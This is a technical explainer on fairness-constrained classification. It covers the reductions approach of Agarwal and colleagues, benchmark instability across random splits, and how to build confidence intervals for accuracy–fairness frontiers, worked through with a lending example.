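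Yao and colleagues suggest a better proxy, an S-shaped curve that turns each distance into a number between 0 and 1, so that no single person can have a large effect. If every value lies within γ of 0 or 1, the proxy differs from the real gap by at most 2γ. A steeper curve makes γ smaller, but it also flattens the gradient, which was the original difficulty. Lohaus and colleagues instead keep a crude proxy as a penalty during training and choose the penalty weight by measuring the real gap. They train with a weight of 0 and a weight of 1, check that the two classifiers favor different groups, and then halve the interval ten times. With the linear model on CelebA, this reduced the gap to 2 points at an error rate of 19%.

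### Reweighting and relabeling

Kamiran and Calders had avoided the problem by changing the training data. Their reweighting method gives each record a weight that removes the statistical link between group and label. Of the lender's 700 borrowers in group 0, 560 repaid. Overall, 74% of borrowers repaid, so without the link 518 of the 700 would have repaid. Each of the 560 repayers therefore gets a weight of 518/560, or 0.925. Defaulters in group 0 get 1.3, repayers in group 1 get 1.23, and defaulters in group 1 get 0.65. After weighting, both groups have a base rate of 74%.

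Relabeling reaches the same base rates by changing labels. The lender first trains an ordinary classifier and uses its scores to find borderline people. The lender then relabels the 42 lowest-scoring repayers in group 0 as defaulters and the 42 highest-scoring defaulters in group 1 as repayers, and trains the final classifier on the altered records.

Both methods work with any training algorithm. But they equalize the labels in the training data, and a classifier trained on those labels can still select the groups at different rates. Each method also produces a single classifier, so the lender can't choose a tolerance.

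### The constraint as a game

Agarwal and colleagues keep the real selection rates in the constraint. They reduce the constrained problem to a series of ordinary classification problems that give some mistakes more weight than others. Good software for these problems already exists, and that software needs no information about fairness or groups beyond the weights.

They compare each group's selection rate r_a with the overall selection rate r and require, for every group,

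r_a − r ≤ c and r − r_a ≤ c.

With two groups, there are four inequalities. Mixing classifiers averages their selection rates and error rates, so both are linear in the mixing probabilities. This linearity makes the problem tractable, even though the rates jump when a model's parameters change.

The limit c applies to each group's difference from the overall rate, not to the gap between the groups. Since r = π₀r₀ + π₁r₁, group 0 differs from the overall rate by π₁ times the gap, and group 1 differs by π₀ times the gap. The larger difference is therefore the larger group's share times the gap. For the lender with 700 and 300 borrowers, a limit of 5 points allows a gap of 5/0.7, or about 7.1 points. With groups of equal size, it would allow 10. Comparing these results with a paper that reports the gap requires this conversion.

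Next, each inequality k gets a penalty weight λₖ of zero or more, which leads to the Lagrangian

L(Q, λ) = error rate of Q + Σ λₖ × (violationₖ − c),

where Q is a randomized classifier and violationₖ is the left-hand side of the inequality. Agarwal and colleagues treat L as the payment in a game between two players. One chooses Q and tries to make L small. The other chooses the weights, which may add up to at most B, and tries to make L large. If Q breaks a limit, the second player's best reply is to put the whole of B on the worst violation, and if Q breaks none, the best reply is to set every weight to zero. With a large B, breaking a limit by much is therefore too expensive for the first player. At an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing their choice, Q is close to the most accurate randomized classifier that respects the limits.

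### The costs for demographic parity

For fixed weights, the first player has a simple task. Let λ₀ be the weight on "group 0 is above the overall rate" minus the weight on "group 0 is below it", and define λ₁ in the same way. Each person in the training data then has a cost C⁰ for being refused and a cost C¹ for being approved:

C⁰ = 1 if the person repaid, and 0 otherwise
C¹ = (1 if the person defaulted, and 0 otherwise) + λ_a/π_a − (λ₀ + λ₁).

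Suppose λ₀ = 0.1 and λ₁ = 0. The penalty for approving someone rises by 0.1/0.7 − 0.1 ≈ 0.043 in group 0 and falls by 0.1 in group 1.

| Person | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, repaid | 0.043 | 1 | 0.957 |
| Group 0, defaulted | 1.043 | 0 | 1.043 |
| Group 1, repaid | −0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Group 1, defaulted | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The last column is the difference between the two costs. A program that accepts weighted records can minimize the total cost by using this difference as each record's weight and the cheaper decision as its label. In this example the cheaper decision always matches the real outcome, so the method only reweights the data. If the extra cost or discount rises above 1, the method also changes labels. With a discount of more than 1, for example, approving a defaulter in group 1 is cheaper than refusing, so the training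 data would label that person "approve". Kamiran and Calders also changed weights or labels, but they fixed the changes in advance, while the reductions method bases them on the selection rates of the classifiers trained so far.

Under these costs, approving a member of group 0 who repays with probability η has an expected cost of 1 − η + 0.043, and refusing has an expected cost of η, so approval has the lower expected cost when η is above 0.521. In group 1 the threshold is 0.45. The exact rule gives the same thresholds when the penalty weight on the gap is 0.03, so a lender with unlimited data and a flexible enough model that included the group as a feature would get the exact frontier.

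### The algorithm

The second player starts with a running total θₖ of zero for each inequality. Each round has four steps.

1. Turn the totals into penalty weights, λₖ = B × exp(θₖ)/(1 + Σ exp(θⱼ)).
2. Calculate the costs and train a classifier on them.
3. Measure the new classifier's selection rates on the training data, and add η × (violationₖ − c) to each total. Here η is a fixed step size, not a probability.
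4. Average all the classifiers and all the penalty weights so far, and check whether to stop.

This way of updating the weights is called the exponentiated gradient method. In the first round all four weights equal B/5 and cancel out, so the lender trains an ordinary classifier. Suppose it approves 72% of applicants overall, 75% of group 0 and 65% of group 1. Group 0 is then 3 points above the overall rate and group 1 is 7 points below it. If c is 1 point, the totals for these two gaps rise by 0.02η and 0.06η, while the other two totals fall. The next round therefore penalizes approvals more in group 0 and less in group 1.

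Individual classifiers may keep overshooting, favoring first one group and then the other, but their average settles down. The algorithm stops when neither player could gain more than a small number ν by switching from its average choice to its best reply. It then returns a randomized classifier, which picks one of the trained classifiers with equal probability for each decision.

At that point the training error is within 2ν of the lowest error any randomized classifier can reach while meeting the limits, and no violation exceeds its limit by more than (1 + 2ν)/B. With B = 10, a violation could be about 10 points over the limit; to keep the excess to about 1 point, B must be 100. Agarwal and colleagues show that for two groups the method needs at most 16B² log(5)/ν² rounds, which is about 2.6 billion for B = 100 and ν = 0.01. They ran the method many times on data sets of up to 60,000 people,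 so real runs must stop far sooner.

These guarantees assume that each round finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error. In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression and boosted decision trees, which minimize smooth losses and may not find that classifier. The method therefore still uses a proxy for error, but it adjusts the penalties according to the actual selection rates. A classifier that gives two groups equal average scores but selects them at rates 20 points apart would not satisfy the constraint.

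### Why two groups need only a one-dimensional search

For lenders who can't defend random decisions, Agarwal and colleagues propose trying many penalty weights and picking one of the resulting classifiers. With two groups this is easy. The four weights affect training only through the extra cost of approval in each group, δ₀ and δ₁, and the cost formula implies

π₀δ₀ + π₁δ₁ = 0.

The lender's choice of δ₀ fixes δ₁ at −π₀δ₀/π₁. In the example, if δ₀ is 0.043, δ₁ is −0.1. The lender can therefore train one classifier for each of, say, fifty values of δ₀, and each will have its own error rate and gap. Training one model that covers all the penalty weights would avoid the fifty runs.

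Three groups require a search in two dimensions and four groups a search in three, which Agarwal and colleagues considered too computationally demanding. In their tests with two groups, the simpler grid search sometimes failed to reach the smallest violations on the training data, but it performed almost the same as the full method on test data.

### What the guarantee covers

Agarwal and colleagues also prove guarantees for people outside the training data. The excess error over the best classifier within the limits shrinks as the whole training set grows, usually in proportion to 1/√n. The excess violation for each group shrinks as that group's share of the records grows in number. If a lender quadruples its records for group 0 alone, the guarantee on error improves, but the guarantee on group 1's selection rate barely changes.

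The guarantee is much too loose to use as a numerical limit. Three quarters of Adult is about 36,600 people, of whom about 12,100 are women. Putting these numbers into the theorem, and ignoring the model-complexity term, gives an allowance of 9.6 points on the violation for women, at 80% confidence. This corresponds to a gap of about 14 points, when the gap on Adult with no constraint is only about 20. The theorem is useful instead for showing how the errors depend on sample size.

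### The experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four data sets, each with one random split into 75% for training and 25% for testing.

| Data set | People | Prediction | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Men and women |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | Reoffending | White and black defendants |
| Law school | 20,649 | Passing the bar exam | White and black students |
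| Dutch census | 60,420 | Prestigious occupation | Men and women |

"A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification" also tests its method on the Adult dataset with four groups, defined by combining sex and race. It compares the method with reweighting, relabeling, the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues, and classifiers with no constraint. Because post-processing uses group membership, the paper includes it as a feature for every method.

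"A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification" ran the method with limits from 0.001 to 0.1. On the Adult dataset, where 67% of the people are men, these limits correspond to gaps of 0.15 to 15 percentage points. The paper then selected the classifiers on the convex envelope of the training results, which is the lower edge of the plot of error against violation, and measured them on the test data. Selecting on the training data avoids favoring classifiers that were lucky on the test set.

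Almost every method removed much of the disparity without adding much error, and error rates varied far less than violations. The exception was the Dutch census, which had the largest relative increase in error. The published comparison is a set of plots, but Lohaus and colleagues give figures for the same census. With a linear model, their method cut the gap from 17 points to 2 and raised the error rate from 19% to 23%. Their models didn't use the group as a feature, so the error increase in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment may have been smaller.

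Relabeling often produced classifiers that another method beat on both accuracy and fairness. Reweighting produced classifiers on the frontier, though many still had a substantial disparity. Post-processing brought the violation statistically close to zero, sometimes with more errors than the reductions method made at a similar violation. The reductions method matched or beat all of them within statistical uncertainty, and in the main comparison only it let the user choose a point along the trade-off curve. An appendix adds partial versions of reweighting and relabeling, which also produce curves.

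The plots show 95% bands around the test error of the reductions method. With one split and a fixed set of classifiers, such bands can reflect chance variation in who is in the test set. On COMPAS, with about 1,980 test cases and an error rate near 33%, this variation alone gives roughly ±2 points, and on Adult it gives about ±0.6. If one classifier is a point less accurate than another on COMPAS, the gap is therefore smaller than the uncertainty in either error rate. But because all the classifiers are tested on the same cases, the difference between two of them can be more precise than the separate bands imply.

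The bands don't show how the curve would move with different people in the training set. Changing the training set would change the classifiers, and perhaps which of them lie on the envelope, so measuring this effect requires repeating the whole procedure on many splits. The bands also cover only the error rate, and the plots have no interval for the constraint violation of the reductions method's classifiers, even though the gap in selection rates is usually noisier than the error rate. On Adult's test set, with both selection rates near 20%, the gap has a margin of about ±1.5 points, more than twice that of the error rate. A classifier with a measured gap of 1 point could easily have a true gap of 2.

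### Constraints that fail on new data

*Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (Xue, Sun and Yurochkin, 2023) proves that, under standard assumptions, a classifier whose training gap is exactly at the tolerance will stay within it later only about half the time. A larger gap permits fewer errors, so training pushes the gap up to the tolerance. The true gap differs from the training gap by chance and is about as likely to be larger as smaller. More data makes the excess smaller but leaves the probability of exceeding the tolerance near one half. With 1,000 training records and a standard error of 3.2 points, a lender's true gap would exceed the tolerance by about 2.5 points on average when it does exceed it. On Adult, the average excess would be only about a third of a point.

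The result applies when the constraint restricts the classifier, and it assumes a large sample and a model with a fixed number of parameters. A very flexible model could do worse. Failure is also more likely with several constraints. If three independent constraints each hold half the time, all three hold only one time in eight.

The remedy is to train with a stricter tolerance. To be 95% sure of a true gap of at most 10 points, the lender should subtract 1.645 standard errors, or 5.3 points, and train for a gap of at most 4.7 points. This margin depends on the classifier and generally makes the constraint non-convex. Xue and colleagues therefore require the constraint to hold under every reweighting of the training records within a small fixed distance of equal weights. In large samples this has the same effect as the margin.

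They tested the method on the Adult dataset with logistic regression, using tolerances from 1 to 5 points and 100 repetitions. Ordinary training met the tolerance on test data about half the time, as the theory predicts. Their method met it about as often as intended, for targets of 60%, 75%, 90% and 95%. They report that moving from ordinary training to the 95% target increased the error rate by about 2%.

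Agarwal and colleagues loosen the constraint's limits so that an unlucky sample doesn't exclude the best classifier that truly satisfies the original constraint. This makes sense for a theorem about accuracy. A lender with a legal limit on the gap should instead tighten the constraint and expect a somewhat higher error rate than a frontier drawn from training gaps would suggest.

### Later use

Microsoft released the Python package Fairlearn in May 2018, and Agarwal and colleagues link to it from the page for their paper. Researchers have since compared other methods with the reductions method in experiments and based new algorithms on it. In 2023, Yao and colleagues compared it with their own proxy and reported promising results for the proxy.

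Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, extend the game from the 2018 method to more than two classes and replace each full training run with a few gradient steps on a weighted smooth loss. Their guarantee also includes a term for imperfect training, which the 2018 theory leaves out. They report a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than four other methods that act during training.

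Zhang and colleagues did not include the 2018 method among those four because they compared only methods that handle many classes and don't use the group to decide. But Adult, one of their four data sets, has only two classes, and the 2018 method works there without using the group to decide. Their results therefore don't show whether the new algorithm improves on the original for the problem the original was designed to solve.

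## Ten random splits: the benchmark that showed how unstable the results are

Agarwal and colleagues (2018) tested their method on one random split of each data set. Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues compared several methods on ten splits of each data set in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (2018, published at a conference in 2019). They found that a method's fairness could change a lot from one split to the next.

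Their benchmark uses five data sets. Two come from ProPublica's collection of COMPAS records from Broward County, Florida.

| Data set | People | Prediction | Test set | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ricci | 118 | Promotion of firefighters after an exam | 39 | 16 points |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Good or bad credit risk | 333 | 5.5 points |
| ProPublica, violent | 4,010 | Rearrest for a violent crime within two years | 1,337 | 2.7 points |
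| ProPublica | 6,167 | Any rearrest within two years | 2,056 | 2.2 points |
| Adult | 30,162 | Income above $50,000 | 10,054 | 1.0 point |

The last column is a rough estimate of the gap's standard error and is not a result of the benchmark. It assumes two groups of equal size and a classifier that selects half of each, which gives a standard error of 1/√n for a test set of n people. The standard error is larger if the groups differ in size and smaller if the selection rates are far from one half. On Ricci, even a perfectly fair classifier would often show a gap of more than 15 points.

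Each split put two thirds of the people in the training set and one third in the test set. Every method received the same ten splits and the same preprocessing. Earlier researchers had often built data preparation into the code for their own method, which made it hard to tell what caused a difference in results.

Friedler and colleagues chose four fairness methods with available code. Calders and Verwer's method trains a separate naive Bayes model for each group and adjusts the probabilities until the gap closes. Feldman and colleagues' method edits each feature so that it has the same distribution in both groups, and passes the data to any ordinary classifier. The other two were Kamishima's penalty and Zafar's covariance constraint. They compared these methods with four classifiers that have no fairness constraint: a support vector machine, a decision tree, naive Bayes and logistic regression.

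### Two parity measures and a rectangle

The first parity measure is the less favored group's selection rate divided by the other group's. The second is 1 minus the signed gap between the two rates. Both equal 1 at exact parity.

When selection rates are low, the ratio varies much more than the difference. Suppose a classifier selects 20% of men and 16% of women, for a ratio of 0.80. If the women's rate drops by one percentage point, the ratio falls to 0.75, while the difference measure falls only from 0.96 to 0.95. Random selection of the Adult test set would give this classifier's ratio a standard deviation of about 0.04, so a spread well above that must have another cause.

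To show how stable each method was on the Adult dataset, Friedler and colleagues drew a rectangle for it on a chart of accuracy against the parity ratio. The rectangle is centered on the method's mean accuracy and mean ratio over the ten splits, and each side is one standard deviation long on its axis. A long side on the ratio axis means that the method's fairness depended heavily on the split.

The rectangle, which extends half a standard deviation either side of the mean on each measure, is not a confidence interval. If the results follow a normal distribution, only about 38% of splits fall within that range on one measure, and about 15% on both if the two measures vary independently. A 95% interval for the mean would extend about 0.7 standard deviations each way if the ten results were independent, and it would probably have to be wider because the ten splits reuse the same people.

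Overlapping rectangles can also mislead. If one method is a point more accurate than another on all ten splits, but both go up and down by three points depending on the split, their rectangles will overlap almost completely. The plot doesn't show that the first method was more accurate every time. A center near 1 doesn't guarantee fair classifiers either. A method that favors men by 5 points on half the splits and women by 5 points on the other half has an average gap of zero, even though every classifier it produced has a 5-point gap.

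### No overall winner

No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every data set, and a single method's results varied greatly across splits. On the Adult data set, with sex as the protected attribute, Friedler and colleagues thought Zafar's method potentially offered the best balance of fairness and accuracy, but found it less attractive because its parity ratio had a large standard deviation. When they defined groups by race and sex together, the standard deviation was much larger than for either attribute alone. One plausible reason is that the method constrains the average score, so the selection rate can still vary.

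Data encoding also affected the results. Feldman's method combined with a support vector machine was consistently more accurate when race was recorded as "white" or "not white" than when every category was listed. Fairness changed less.

Friedler and colleagues made three recommendations based on this. Researchers should report results for more than one reasonable way of preparing the data, and use the same preparation when comparing methods. They should introduce a new fairness measure only if it behaves differently from existing ones, many of which rise and fall together; error rates by class plus either of the two parity measures make a good minimal set. They should also report both performance and stability over a moderate number of random splits, since one split appears to be insufficient.

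Later work supports the finding that no method is best overall. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues, 2024) compared seven methods that act during training, varying the random seed, the network's size and the training settings. On Adult, the ranking by accuracy and demographic parity changed with the settings. With each method at its best settings, several had similar frontiers. A comparison under one group of settings may therefore mostly show which method those settings suit.

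### Who is in the test set and who is in the training set

A new split changes both the training records and the test records, so the benchmark can't separate their effects. The distinction matters for reducing the spread, because a larger test set reduces only the variation that comes from testing. Suppose the lender's measured gap has a standard error of 3.2 points from the test set, and that training on different records shifts the true gap with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the two sources are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(3.2² + 2²), or about 3.8 points. Four times as many test cases would cut it to about 2.6, but no number of test cases could bring it below 2.

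For small groups, the outcome of an audit can depend entirely on which people are in the test set. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) trained boosted trees on 20 random splits of COMPAS and of Adult. They compared the selection rate of each subgroup, such as people of one race within one age band, with the rate for everyone else. A common rule reports a violation when the difference exceeds 10 percentage points. For one small group in COMPAS, it would have reported one on roughly half the splits. Ferrara and colleagues instead put an interval around each measured difference, reported a violation only when the interval excluded zero, and found no violation for that group on any split.

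That consistency partly reflects a lack of evidence, because a test on very few people will almost never find a violation. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a classifier refuses 90% of the population, a group of fewer than 35 people will pass the test even if all of them are refused. For one large group in Adult, however, the interval showed a clear difference that the 10-point rule missed.

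Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, studied the effect of the training set separately by keeping the test set fixed and training 101 models on resampled versions of the training data. They repeated this for ten splits. Records are drawn at random with replacement, so each version includes some people several times and leaves out about 37% of the people in the original training set. This imitates a lender who happened to collect different records.

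For each person in the test set, they calculated self-consistency, the chance that two of the models give that person the same decision. If B₁ of the B models say yes and B₀ say no, it equals

1 − 2B₀B₁/(B(B − 1)).

A value of 1 means all the models agree, and about 0.5 means they split evenly. With random forests on COMPAS, about half the people scored below 0.7, so for each of them at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter of the people, the models were almost evenly divided. Yet the average differences between the racial groups' error rates were small.

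Cooper and colleagues conclude that most fairness benchmarks are close to fair once researchers average over many models, and that the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy has little empirical support. Their argument works better for error rates than for demographic parity. With logistic regression on COMPAS, the difference in false positive rates averaged 2.1 points with a standard deviation of 1.8, so one model could easily show a difference that another would not. But averaging won't remove the parity gaps of around 20 points that ordinary models have on Adult, where the base rates of men and women differ by about as much.

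### Seeds, data order and arithmetic

Even with the same people in both sets, training a neural network twice can give two different gaps. The network starts from random weights, and training goes through the records in a new random order on each pass. A number called the seed usually controls both.

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, tested these two sources separately. They trained a small network to predict income from one split of US census data, 50 times with the same data order but different starting weights, and 50 times with the same starting weights but different data orders. They tracked each run's fairness from the 100th to the 300th pass through the data, after accuracy had settled. When only the starting weights differed, the runs' demographic parity gaps rose and fell almost together, with an average correlation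 of 0.96 between pairs of runs. When only the order differed, the correlation was 0.03. Data order therefore caused nearly all the variation, and the most recent batches of records had the strongest effect.

Women with high incomes, the smallest subgroup in these data, were almost twice as likely as any other subgroup to have their prediction change during those passes. This instability affects the demographic parity gap more than it affects overall accuracy, because the gap depends on selection rates within groups.

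The researchers suggest measuring fairness after each of the later passes of a single training run, which takes less compute than training repeatedly. For average odds, a measure based on the groups' true and false positive rates, the spread within one run closely matched the spread across 200 runs. This method captures only variation from training on a fixed split, and anyone using it should not choose among the hundreds of models it provides based on the test data.

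More recent evidence comes from speech recognition, where the measure is the share of words a system gets wrong, not a selection rate. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted the same speech model with six seeds. For Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate, the six results spanned 4.68 points, while the usual 95% interval from one run was 1.76 points wide. On a separate test of accents, increasing the number of recordings from 2,333 to 8,998 made the interval for the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's nine times narrower, but the standard deviation across seeds barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.22.

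The size of this effect may differ for a lender's classifier. The six versions had nearly identical error rates on recordings like their training data and diverged on other kinds of speech. Adapting the model on more varied data also reduced the effect of the seed. But the accent test shows that an interval based on test cases leaves out the uncertainty due to the seed.

Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee identical models either. *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* reports that runs with the same seed, data, software and hardware still produced different models. Rounding in a trained model's calculations can also change its decisions. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) ran a language model on 204,204 classification decisions and changed only the rounding. This reversed 41 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another, with only about 22 reversals common to both.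 None of the audit results changed in their main tests.

A larger change did affect an audit. When Zhang and Chu ran a second language model in a compressed format, it selected 54% of people instead of 45%, and its parity gap by sex fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points, below the audit's limit of 5. When they made the compressed model select as many people as the original, it failed the audit again. With the original thresholds, pass-or-fail results changed only where sampling error already made them uncertain.

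### Fairness methods can add to the spread

In *Searching for Fairer Machine Learning Ensembles*, Feffer, Hirzel and colleagues (2023) studied ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. They measured how much the parity ratio varied across repeated splits of 13 data sets. Within each data set, they rescaled the standard deviations so that the most stable configuration scored 0 and the least stable scored 1, and then averaged them.

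| | No fairness method | Pre-processing | In-processing | Post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Bagging | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Boosting | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Voting | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Stacking | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

For single models, pre-processing and in-processing more than doubled the spread. Bagging, which trains many models on resampled data and combines their predictions, reduced the spread in every column, but the average parity ratio was usually somewhat worse. A lender who must stay within a fixed tolerance might accept a worse average, because a method with a good average can still exceed the tolerance on many splits.

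### Unstable decisions behind a stable gap

Two classifiers can both approve 75% of group 0 and 65% of group 1, and so have the same demographic parity gap, while approving different people. *Different Horses for Different Courses* measures this disagreement as the share of people who get different decisions from at least two models of similar accuracy. On Adult, the share was 17% for ordinary training and 30% for training with a penalty on the parity gap. On COMPAS, it was 93% and 99%. These figures are high partly because a person is counted even if only one model differs from the rest, so they are a poor guide to how often two particular models disagree.

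One can reasonably argue that these unstable predictions are not very worrying. A classifier has to set a cutoff somewhere, and for someone with a 50% chance of repaying, approval and refusal are equally likely to be mistakes. Many of the unstable cases do seem to be hard to classify. On the Adult dataset, Cooper and colleagues found an error rate close to 40% among people with a self-consistency below 0.75, compared with 17% overall.

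An applicant who would have received a loan if the lender had shuffled its data differently has good reason to object, particularly if the lender claims that the decision reflects the applicant's own record. Lay people surveyed for *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) thought that such disagreement between good models threatens the fairness of outcomes. They strongly opposed using one model and ignoring the disagreement, and also opposed choosing the outcome at random. The second objection also applies to the randomized classifiers that make the frontier convex. The instability can also differ between groups. On the Adult dataset, Cooper and colleagues' models disagreed more about men than about women.

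*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) cites evidence that fairness constraints can increase disagreement between models, but that combining models in an ensemble can often reduce it while keeping the fairness. A vote of 51 to 50 is still close to arbitrary, so Cooper and colleagues let their ensemble abstain when the models disagree too much. With a minimum self-consistency of 0.75, a simple ensemble of random forests would abstain on almost half the cases in COMPAS. Somebody else then has to decide those cases, and a parity gap measured only on the rest leaves those decisions out. If a lender's staff approve more of these applicants from one group than from the other, the measured gap could be within the lender's tolerance even though the gap across all applicants exceeds it.

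## Building a frontier with intervals from repeated splits, step by step

Results can change a lot from one split to the next, so researchers often repeat an experiment on several splits and put intervals around the average results. The textbook formula for those intervals assumes that the results are independent, but splits of one data set reuse the same people. Ignoring this overlap can make an inconclusive result look clear. Suppose a lender has records of 3,000 people, 2,100 from group 0 and 900 from group 1, and wants to draw a frontier for one training method.

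### The procedure

1. Before looking at any results, fix the tolerances, for example 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20 points, and list the model settings to try.
2. Draw K random splits. The lender draws ten, each with 2,000 people for training and 1,000 for testing, and keeps the groups in the same proportions, so every test set has 700 people from group 0 and 300 from group 1.
3. On each split, set aside 500 of the 2,000 training people as validation data. For every tolerance and every setting, train a classifier on the other 1,500.
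4. At each tolerance, pick the setting with the lowest validation error among those that keep the validation gap within the tolerance, or the one with the smallest validation gap if none does. Retrain with that setting on all 2,000 people.
5. Measure the error rate and signed gap of each retrained classifier on the test set.
6. At each tolerance, calculate the mean and standard deviation of the ten error rates, and do the same for the ten gaps.

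The formulas below count the 500 people in the validation set as training data because the lender uses them to build the classifier. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* (Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) likewise allows the training procedure to include the choice of settings.

With ten settings, step 3 takes 500 training runs. Post-processing takes much less computation. For example, the method in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2025) adjusts an existing classifier to meet a constraint without retraining it, so the lender would train 100 classifiers and adjust each one for the five tolerances.

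Training repeatedly on a single split is a poor substitute for drawing new splits, because every run is tested on the same people. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) measured the benefit of 20 training runs on one fixed split of simulated data. The runs helped about as much as making the test set 2.1 times as large when the model was a neural network, but gave no benefit with ridge regression, which produces the same model every time.

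### Averaging the ten curves

The lender now has ten curves and can average them in two ways. The simpler way is to average at a fixed tolerance. For example, the lender takes the ten classifiers trained with a tolerance of 5 points, averages their error rates and signed gaps, and plots the result as one point. The average gap may be 4 points or 7, which is useful to know before using that tolerance. The averaged point also describes a randomized classifier that the lender could use, which picks one of the ten at random for each applicant.

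The other way is to average at a fixed achieved gap. The lender connects the measured points on each split, reads off the error rate where the curve crosses a gap of 5 points, and averages the ten readings. This compares methods at the same gap, but on some splits the curve may never get down to 5 points. If the lender drops those splits, the average covers only the splits on which the method did well.

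The crossing point also depends on a noisy test gap. Suppose chance moves a split's whole curve 3 points to the right or left. At a measured gap of 5 points, the lender then reads the error rate of a classifier whose true gap is 2 or 8 points. Because the frontier is convex, the average of those two error rates is higher than the error rate at a true gap of 5. In the example with evenly spread repayment probabilities, this bias is only 0.02 points, so the missing splits are usually the bigger problem. Averaging at a fixed tolerance avoids both problems.

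### Why the test data must not choose the points

If the lender uses test results to remove every dominated point from the final chart, the curve will look too good, because classifiers that got lucky on the test data are more likely to stay on it. If twenty classifiers have the same true error rate, and their measured rates vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the lowest measured rate will be about 1.1 points below the true rate on average. Picking the smallest measured gap also tends to understate the true gap.

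Averaging over splits doesn't help, because the bias goes in the same direction on every split. An interval around the average will be centered in the wrong place, and many splits may make it narrow enough to look convincing. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues make the general point that breaking the "untouched test set" principle usually leads to optimistic estimates. The lender should use validation data to decide which tolerances to keep, then plot the test results for all of them, including any point that turns out to be dominated.

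### The sampling error of the gap

Each of the lender's test sets has 700 people from one group and 300 from the other. For a classifier that selects 25% of each group, the usual formula for the difference between two rates gives a standard error of 3.0 points for the gap. Ferrara and colleagues write the variance with a four-by-four matrix, but their formula gives the same result in large samples.

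This classifier's true gap is zero, but chance alone gives it an average absolute gap of 2.4 points, which is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard error. The bias shrinks as the true gap grows. With the same standard error, the average absolute gap is 3.5 points for a true gap of 3 and 5.1 for a true gap of 5, and the bias is negligible by 10 points. Taking absolute values therefore compresses the left end of the frontier, where true gaps of 0 and 3 points appear only 1.1 points apart.

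Averaging ten absolute gaps does not remove this bias, so step 5 records the signed gap. But signed gaps from different splits can cancel out. To find the typical size of the gap regardless of which group it favors, the lender can average the squared gaps and subtract the squared standard error, which is how much chance adds to a squared gap on average.

The ratio of selection rates needs an interval too. *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2018) derives one for large samples. For German Credit, with groups defined by origin, the paper reports a ratio of 0.77 with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 0.87. The estimate fails the four-fifths rule, but the interval includes values above 0.8, so we can't tell from these data whether the true ratio passes.

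### The usual interval and the corrected one

At one of its tolerances, the lender finds a mean error rate of 20.0% with a standard deviation of 1.0 point across the ten splits, and a mean signed gap of 3.0 points with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The usual 95% interval is

mean ± t × s × √(1/K),

where s is the standard deviation across splits and t is 2.26 for ten results. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, replace 1/K with

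1/K + n_test/n_train,

where n_test and n_train are the sizes of the test and training sets. For the lender this is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 in place of 0.1, which makes the intervals about two and a half times as wide.

| Measure | Mean | Standard deviation | Usual half-width | Corrected half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 20.0% | 1.0 point | 0.7 points | 1.8 points |
| Signed gap | 3.0 points | 2.5 points | 1.8 points | 4.4 points |

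The usual interval for the gap runs from 1.2 to 4.8 points, so the method appears to favor group 0. The corrected interval runs from −1.4 to 7.4 points, which includes zero, so it is consistent with parity.

The usual formula must be wrong, because it narrows the interval even when the lender just draws more splits of the same data. If the lender drew 100 splits instead of ten and found the same standard deviation, the usual half-width for the gap would fall to 0.5 points. The corrected half-width would fall only to about 3.5 points, and more splits would barely change it.

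The correction comes from a short calculation. Imagine repeating the whole study with 3,000 new people each time. Let σ² be the variance of a single split's result across these studies, and ρ the correlation between the results of two splits in the same study. The mean of K results then has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

The ten results in one study vary less than σ² suggests, because anything unusual about these 3,000 people affects all the splits alike and so doesn't show in the spread. On average, s² equals σ²(1 − ρ). Dividing the first expression by the second gives

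variance of the mean = s² × (1/K + ρ/(1 − ρ)).

Nobody knows ρ, so Nadeau and Bengio approximate it by assuming that a person's result depends on the size of the training set but not on who is in it. Two splits are then correlated only because their test sets share people. Two random test sets of 1,000 drawn from the same 3,000 people share a third of their members on average, so ρ is 1/3 and ρ/(1 − ρ) is 1/2, which equals n_test/n_train.

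Nadeau and Bengio's derivation applies to any measure that averages one number per person. For the error rate, the number is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The derivation also covers the gap, as long as every test set has the same group sizes. If group 0 makes up 70% of each test set and group 1 makes up 30%, a selected member of group 0 counts as 1/0.7, a selected member of group 1 as −1/0.3, and everyone else as 0. The average of these numbers is the signed gap.

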